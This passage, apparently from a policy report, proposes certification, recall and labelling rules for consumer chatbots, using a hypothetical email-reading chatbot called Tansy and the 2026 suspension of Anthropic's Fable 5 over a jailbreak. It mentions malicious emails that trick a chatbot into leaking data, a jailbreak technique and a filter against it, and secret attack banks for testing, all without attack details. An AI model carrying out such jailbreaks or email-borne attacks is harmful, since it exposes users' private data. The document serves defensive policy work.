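People can also suffer when they lose a version they rely on. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of them missed a companion, and others had built their work around the way the model answered. Someone with poor eyesight might depend on Tansy to read her email aloud. A dangerous connector should still be shut off, but these losses are a good reason to disable as little as possible, keep old conversations readable, and give users a date for the next decision.

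### Notice and remedy

Fellgate has an account for every user and can contact nearly all of them, so it is better placed than most companies that recall products. The CPSC told WHIO, a local broadcaster, that direct notice is the most effective way to get people to respond. Fellgate should send a notice in the app and by email, including to people who haven't opened Tansy for months, because their data may still be on its servers.

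The email should contain no links, because criminals will send fake recall notices within hours of a real one, and the users most at risk are those whose inboxes have just been read. Instead, the notice can ask users to open the app or look up Tansy in the certifier's register. It should state which dates and data the flaw affected, what Fellgate has switched off, and what the user has to do, such as changing a bank password. A person should write the notice, because Tansy could make mistakes when explaining its own leak.

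Choosing a remedy is harder, because a refund means little to someone on the free plan and repairing the chatbot doesn't undo a leak. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that gaps between regulators already leave people harmed by AI without redress. A listing could guarantee more redress than the law does. If Fellgate's insurance paid $200 to each person whose email had leaked, and a tenth of its ten thousand users were affected, the bill would be $200,000. That would be hard for a small company to pay but routine for an insurer, which would then have a strong interest in how well Fellgate tests its connectors.

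The register should keep the record permanently, even if Fellgate goes bankrupt or renames Tansy. Useful measures of the recall would be the time from the first report to the switch-off, the number of accounts that leaked, and the share of those account holders Fellgate notified. The CPSC's correction rate would be useless here because a server repair reaches all users at once. Before the certifier restores the listing, its testers should repeat the original attack several hundred times and spend a few days looking for variations.

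### Copies that stay in use

Fellgate rents its model, so the developer can withdraw a flawed version from everyone who uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it publishes the file for anyone to download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such models are difficult to control once released, and lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as the eighth of its ten gaps.

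A recall of an open-weight model is therefore closer to the Federal Pacific case than to a server change. The developer can publish a corrected file and a warning, but the old copies keep running in products whose owners may never hear of the recall. The certifier can search its register for the file's fingerprint and alert every listed company that uses it. Retraining a model changes the fingerprint, so the scope statement should also name the original model that a company retrained. The certifier can't stop people from using unlisted chatbots, but an email provider can refuse to connect them.

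### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market, although it never called this a recall. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to that model and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that sorting users by nationality on a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

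The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique helped find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company that was losing money every day the models were off, and officials may have known more than they wrote. But a company that doesn't know the grounds for an order can't easily fix the problem or show that there isn't one.

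The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a large improvement, but if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter may also block harmless requests (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*).

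The order showed that a government can have a model switched off within hours, but it lacked most of what a recall procedure needs: published grounds, a severity level, an option short of complete shutdown, and a stated test for restoring the model. It didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so the company's customers could switch to those. But users of a small chatbot built entirely on Fable 5 might have had no service until its owner found a replacement.

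### Powers to stop a system in Britain

Britain has no comparable power over AI, and the committee wants that to change. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as the seventh gap.

The government had already rejected a stronger version of the idea, an emergency "kill switch", in September 2026. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces the BBC's report. The mood may be shifting. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the day should be seen as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to a transcript that the committee's chairman published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

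The government's objection is strong when the fear is that somebody will use a model to attack Britain, since the attacker can be anywhere. It is much weaker for a chatbot that leaks its users' email, because the users are the people in danger, and cutting off the connector in Britain protects British users whatever happens in other countries.

A limited recall power would provide most of the benefit for consumer chatbots. A regulator could order a company to switch off a named feature for a limited time, but would have to give its reasons and go to court for anything longer. The certifier would supply the evidence. The power would matter most when the company refuses to cooperate, has no listing to lose, or has gone bankrupt and left its servers running. It wouldn't reach copies of an open-weight model on people's own computers.

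### Wrongful withdrawal and appeals

Certifiers make mistakes. The software that grades the attacks may misclassify a harmless answer, or a competitor may submit a fake report. If an email provider cuts off every chatbot that loses its listing, an error could ruin Fellgate in a few weeks.

The certifier can act on less certainty when a decision is easier to undo. Suppose switching off the connector for an afternoon costs Fellgate and its users $2,000, and a real attack would do $200,000 of damage in that time. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 1% chance of being true. This reasoning doesn't extend to permanent withdrawal, because switching off the connector already protects users from the attack and gives the certifier time to check the report.

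Fellgate should get the evidence as soon as the certifier suspends the listing, including the text of the attack and the log of what Tansy did. Fellgate needs both to make the repair anyway. The certifier would then have to retire that attack from its secret bank, which is a small loss. Fellgate could reply within two days, and a panel could hear an appeal within ten. ISO/IEC 17065 already requires that the people who decide an appeal had no part in the original decision. At least one panel member should be able to rerun the test independently, because most disputes will be about whether the attack works.

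In a critical case, a suspended feature should stay suspended during an appeal. For a limited fault, such as the slow deletion, the listing can stay valid until the panel decides. It is harder to decide whether Fellgate should be able to claim compensation for a mistaken suspension. Guaranteed compensation would make a certifier hesitate to act quickly on incomplete evidence, which is when users most need it to act, but ruling out compensation would give a careless certifier little reason to improve. A fair compromise would protect the certifier from claims for the first 72 hours if it acted in good faith, and make it liable for negligence after that. If Fellgate wins its appeal, the register should publish the panel's reasons as prominently as it published the suspension.

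## Designing the label and renewing it

Once Fellgate has fixed Tansy or won its appeal, the mark returns to the app, where people who have never opened the certifier's register have to interpret it. Most will look at it for only a second or two, and in that time they should be able to tell what the certifier tested, how recently, and whether the result still holds.

### What 21 users wanted

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who already used AI tools, 18 of them at least daily. They had 20 of the participants sketch how a tool should explain its security and privacy. The researchers advertised the study without mentioning security or privacy.

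Popularity was the most common reason for choosing a tool. Fourteen people mentioned it, and ten of them also took it as a sign that the tool protected its users. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that if he had a problem, everybody else would have it too. This is partly reasonable, since a large company can afford more security staff, but private ChatGPT conversations still appeared in Google's search results. Another participant had heard about that and now used ChatGPT only for generic questions, without logging in.

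Four of the 21 participants asked for independent evaluations. One imagined a website that audited every company and let consumers compare them. Another wanted the government and accredited private bodies to certify together, as with organic food. The count may understate demand, because the participants came up with the idea themselves and some of the other 17 may not have thought of it. Eight participants doubted what companies publish about security and privacy, and three doubted that the privacy controls did anything. An outside test could settle these doubts.

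The study can't show how common any of these views are. All the participants came from one online recruitment site, and they described what they would want, which may differ from what they would use. Even in a random sample, four out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 8% to 40% of users. A Google research gift helped fund the work, and one of the researchers is at Google.

Fellgate should show the label beside the switch that links a user's email, as well as in the app store. Information about security and privacy rarely decided which tool people picked, but about half felt uneasy about taking legal problems, work or other sensitive matters to a tool they already had. A badge in the app store would reach people when they are thinking about price and popularity.

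Cao and colleagues leave open whether users would trust Underwriters Laboratories or Consumer Reports more, and whether certification would change anyone's behaviour. A chatbot company could find out by showing new users the same label with a randomly chosen organization's name on it and counting how many link their email. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, it would need about 1,600 people in each group. The result would show which name persuades more people, but that organization may not be the better tester.

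### Labels on connected devices

Makers of cameras, speakers and other connected devices also have to explain security to shoppers, and researchers have tested labels for these products. In 2021 Pardis Emami-Naeini, who later worked on the interview study, and three colleagues showed 1,371 people individual lines from a proposed label. Participants generally recognised which lines meant more risk. For example, they saw more danger in a device whose maker sold their data than in one whose maker didn't. But a line that reassured them didn't always make them more willing to buy, sometimes because they expected the safer feature to be a nuisance.

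In 2023 the same team tested whether people would pay for security and privacy, giving the 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better practices. They would pay the largest premium for cloud storage that didn't identify them and the smallest for a second login step, mainly because they found it inconvenient.

These results apply only partly to chatbots, because many people pay nothing for theirs, and seven of the 21 people in the interview study named price as a reason for their choice. The result about login steps is still a useful warning, because some users will see Tansy's approval screen, one of its best protections against malicious email, only as an extra button to press.

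People can also trust a symbol without knowing what it means. The padlock that browsers showed beside a web address meant the connection was encrypted. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood this. A fraudulent site could have a padlock too, because a criminal can encrypt a connection as easily as a bank can. Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023.

A chatbot certifier should therefore test the label as well as the product. It could show the label to 200 people and ask them whether the certifier checked that Tansy's answers are true, and whether a malicious email could still trick Tansy. If 160 answered both questions correctly, the share of all consumers who would do so is probably between 74% and 85%. The certifier would have to decide before the test what share was good enough, and redesign the label if the result was lower.

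### Pass or fail, grades and layers

Cao and colleagues list four common formats for consumer labels. A label can show only that a product passed, give it a grade, describe its features, or combine a simple symbol with more detail underneath. They leave the question of which format would suit users of AI tools to future research.

Singapore grades connected devices from level one to level four. Manufacturers declare that their own products meet the first two levels, while a laboratory tests products for levels three and four. This lets small companies start cheaply and gives them a reason to improve. But shoppers who don't know the system won't realise that outside testing starts at level three.

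Grades also go out of date. The European Union's energy label ran from A to G, but appliances improved so much that regulators had to add A+, A++ and A+++. In 2021 they began moving products back to an A to G scale, leaving the top grade almost empty. An unchanged chatbot, by contrast, would tend to deserve a lower grade over time because attackers improve. A chatbot graded B in January could be safer than one graded A the previous June. A certifier can correct for this by retesting its reference chatbot, but shoppers would still compare letters from different dates.

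Descriptions work better for privacy, where people want different things. Nine of the 21 participants in the interview study wanted to know who could access their data, and five wanted to know what the tool stored, trained on or inferred about them. Standard tables help people find these answers. In a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University experiment with 764 people, participants found information faster and more accurately in standardised privacy notices than in full-length policies.

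For Tansy, a layered label is the best choice. The badge would show that the chatbot passed, along with the few facts that affect whether the pass is still valid. The register page behind it would give the answers to the standard privacy questions and the test results, including how long the experts took to break in. Participants in the interview study wanted roughly this arrangement, with a brief summary before they started using a tool and finer detail and controls afterwards.

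### The Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has spent more than three years preparing a layered label of this kind for connected devices, under a voluntary programme run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes a label that combines a shield, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, with a QR code that leads to a public registry. According to CE Pro's *FCC Cyber Trust Mark Program Now One Step Closer to Official Launch*, the details will include the date of authorisation, the laboratory's name, how to change the default password and how long the manufacturer promises support.

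The Biden administration announced the programme in July 2023, and the FCC set up its framework in March 2024. Private companies called label administrators would decide which products could carry the mark, and one of them would lead the others in recommending standards and tests. In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved 11 administrators and chose UL Solutions to lead. The White House (2025) announced the launch on 7 January, less than two weeks before the administration left office.

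UL Solutions gave the FCC its technical and label-design recommendations in June 2025, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026). News broke the same month that Brendan Carr, the FCC's new chairman, had ordered an investigation of UL and other administrators over possible ties to China. TechRadar's *Firm overseeing FCC’s Cyber Trust Mark Program withdraws over ties to China* reports that the concerns included three testing sites belonging to UL's Chinese joint venture. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr’s Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC ‘Internet Of Things’* (2025) criticizes the investigation as baseless and xenophobic.

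UL resigned as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. Briefly's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* quotes its letter, in which UL said it had laid many of the foundations for the role and cited "other considerations". Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had already left in August.

In April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an American nonprofit that certifies connected devices, as the new leader of its cybersecurity label scheme. ioXt will get no federal money, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The administrators have to share ioXt's costs, and ioXt "accepts the risk of loss". The FCC conditionally approved two more administrators in August, but none of the conditionally approved companies could authorise a label until it had signed a trademark agreement and been accredited as a product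 certifier, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

At the end of 2026 shoppers still can't buy a product with the mark. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, wants labels on products in 2027. The law firm Wiley reports in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (October 2026) that the FCC has yet to settle the security requirements, the tests and the registry. Wiley also notes that the programme has no safe harbour, so a company that displays the mark could still be sued over a breach. That gives companies another reason to wait.

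The programme lost months because it had given so much of the work to one company, whether or not UL's Chinese joint venture was a real danger. Some of that work survived because UL had already submitted its recommendations and the FCC owned the mark. A chatbot scheme should likewise have its mark, standard and attack bank held by a body that will continue if any one certifier leaves. The departing certifier's listings could stay valid for perhaps 60 days while another takes over the surveillance.

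A chatbot certifier would also need rules about who may control it, because it would hold working attacks against products that millions of people use. Under the FCC's existing rules, an administrator automatically loses its authority to approve labels if it becomes affiliated with a company whose equipment is on the government's list of security threats. Such rules are fairest when applicants can read them before taking the job.

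The Cyber Trust Mark itself won't cover Tansy, because the FCC's definition requires a device that transmits radio signals and has a sensor or a part that acts on the physical world. A smart speaker with a built-in chatbot would qualify, along with the app and servers it needs. But the definition excludes outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control, so the label might not cover a language model that the speaker's maker rents.

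### Three years between renewals

On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how to run the programme, including how often manufacturers should renew. The Federal Register published the request on 23 November as notice 2026-23812. Comments are due by 23 December and replies by 7 January, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of stakeholders recommended renewal every five years, arguing that a shorter period would burden manufacturers. The FCC's public safety bureau prefers three years because it fears that threats change too fast for five. To renew, a manufacturer would have to show that the product still meets the requirements, including any added since the last certification. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security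 cameras and products marketed to children.

Three years is a reasonable compromise for a smart plug. Its hardware never changes, its software rarely changes, and a manufacturer that sells it for $15 can't pay for a new test every few months. The extra checks on cameras are also sensible, since a hacked camera does more harm than a hacked plug. A chatbot that can read someone's email should get extra checks for the same reason.

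A chatbot also changes much faster than either. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, a three-year certificate would outlast about 15 versions. Retesting after material changes solves most of that problem, but even an unchanged chatbot becomes less safe as attackers learn. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone publishes an attack the chatbot can't resist. The chance of at least one such attack would be 26% after six months, 46% after a year and 84% after three years. Surveillance should catch many of these attacks, and the expiry date limits the damage from those it misses.

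In 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Such frequent renewal is practical because software can check who controls a web address and issue a new certificate in seconds, but a team of experts needs weeks to test Tansy by attacking it. Fellgate's listing can therefore have two renewal periods, a few hours for the automatic check that the listing is still valid and a year for the full test.

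### The TRUSTe seal

A renewal rule does little good if nobody carries it out. TRUSTe (now TrustArc), the privacy certifier that objected to Toysmart's sale of its customer list, licensed a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

In a study first circulated in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without the TRUSTe seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and tested their downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so differences in the type of site didn't fully explain it. Sites with a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to be slightly safer than average.

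SiteAdvisor checked sites for spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, so some of the untrustworthy sites may have kept every promise in their policies. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been better off avoiding sites that displayed it.

Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier checks very little, the dubious site can get the seal as easily as an honest one.

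The same could easily happen with chatbots. If users already treat popularity as a sign of protection, the makers of the most popular chatbots have little need for a mark, and the first applicants may be obscure companion apps that nobody has a reason to trust. A demanding test would keep out the worst of them. If email providers required a listing, the makers of popular chatbots would apply too, even if they didn't need the publicity.

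The certifier should also pay outsiders to repeat Edelman's comparison every year. Using ordinary accounts, they could run the same secret attacks on the listed chatbots and on the 20 most popular unlisted ones. This would test only what an outsider can see, which excludes most of the privacy claims. But if attacks succeeded as often against the listed chatbots as against the unlisted ones, the mark would be worthless as a guide to security, and the public should hear about it.

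TRUSTe also neglected its renewals. It told the public that it reviewed every company with its seal once a year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over charges that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

When TRUSTe missed a review, the seal stayed on the website, and visitors couldn't tell that anything was wrong. TRUSTe could let this happen just by doing nothing, which also saved it the cost of the review.

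Tansy's badge should disappear on its expiry date unless the certifier has recorded a completed renewal. The register should show how many renewals were due each month, and how many the certifier finished on time, finished late or refused. If such figures had been available for TRUSTe, a journalist might have found the missing reviews within a year or two.

### A label for Tansy

The certifier tested release 7.3 in January 2027, but it didn't repeat everything. The new model came from the same developer, so most of the privacy results carried over from release 7.2, which the certifier tested in November 2026. A single test date would make those results look newer than they are. The badge might therefore read:

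> **Tansy 7.3 passed security and privacy tests**
>
> **Status:** Current
>
> **Security tested:** January 2027
>
> **Privacy tested:** November 2026
>
> **Expires:** 30 November 2027
>
> **Covers:** web search, memory, email
>
> **Doesn't cover:** voice calls, "send without asking", whether answers are true
>
> Some attacks may still work. Tap for full results.

The label expires a year after its oldest results, which are from November. If every retest reset the expiry date, Fellgate could update its model twice a year and never have its deletion records inspected again.

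The badge leaves out the attack success rate. Release 7.3's rate of 0.9% would reassure most people but means little without a description of the attacks, so the rate belongs on the register page.

"Status" is the hardest line to get right, because a picture stored in the app would keep showing "Current" after a suspension. The certifier's server can issue a short signed message, valid for four hours, confirming that the listing is in force. Fellgate's server would fetch a new one regularly and pass it to the app, which would hide the badge if the message had expired. The app shouldn't contact the certifier directly, because the certifier would then learn when each person used Tansy.

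The status would have four possible values:

- **Current:** the certifier has tested this release, or it differs only by small changes that the change plan allows.
- **Retesting:** Fellgate has released an urgent repair, and the certifier is still testing it.
- **Suspended:** the certifier has found a problem, and the register explains what users should do.
- **Expired:** the renewal date has passed without a completed test.

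If the certifier's server failed for more than four hours, every listed chatbot would lose its badge at once. That would be embarrassing but harmless, as long as email providers didn't cut off access just because a message was missing. They should cut it off only after a signed suspension or a full day without any message.

Fellgate controls its own app, so it could display "Current" whatever status the certifier sent, and no design can prevent that. But the certifier can check the badge whenever it uses its covert accounts, and treat a false status as deception.

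According to the notice about the Cyber Trust Mark, officials are considering whether to provide the online information in Spanish as well as English, and whether the QR code should lead to a government-hosted address. Tansy's label should be available in every language the app offers. Its link already leads to the certifier's register, which Fellgate can't edit.

### When the listing has to be renewed

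A time limit alone would leave a listing in force for months after a serious change. Event triggers alone would depend on someone noticing the event. The renewal rule needs both:

| Trigger | What has to happen | Effect on the expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| A year has passed since the oldest results | Full test of security and privacy, against the current standard | New date, one year later |
| Material change | The tests that the change affects, before release unless it is an urgent repair | None |
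| New attacks push Tansy over the standard's limit | Repair and retest, within the deadline for the problem's severity | None |
| The standard changes in response to an attack already in use | Test of the new requirement within 90 days | None |
| A different company begins to receive users' data | Inspection of that company's retention, training and staff access before any data moves | None |
| Fellgate has a new owner | The buyer accepts the existing claims before the sale; full test within six months | New date, one year after the full test |

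Ninety days is much shorter than the two years' notice that Intertek gave toaster makers, who have to redesign a product, change their production line and sell their old stock. Fellgate can change its servers in a day, and criminals are already using the attack. Changes to the standard that don't respond to a current attack can wait for the annual test.

A chatbot needs a full test when its owner changes, even if the software stays the same. The old results show how Fellgate's staff handled conversations, and many of those people may leave after a sale. Allowing six months for the test gives the buyer time to settle in, and the certifier's surveillance continues during that period.

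Every chatbot company will object to the annual test, which costs far more than the paperwork for a typical privacy seal. Testing every six months would double what the common fund spends on tests, and the extra money would probably do more good if spent on surveillance, which can reveal a weakness sooner than a second full test. A certifier could also certify a chatbot with no connectors and no memory for two years, because an attacker has much less to gain from it. Wiley's *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* shows that the FCC considered a similar approach when it asked UL to recommend how often each class of product should renew.

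With a fixed expiry date, Fellgate could also lose its listing because of someone else's delay. Qualified testers are so few that no team may be free in November, and ten thousand users could then lose access to their inboxes through Tansy. Fellgate should therefore apply at least 90 days before the date. If it has done so and the certifier is late, the listing can continue for another 30 days, with the reason noted on the register. The certifier shouldn't be able to grant a second extension for any reason, because repeated extensions would leave users with another seal that nobody had reviewed.
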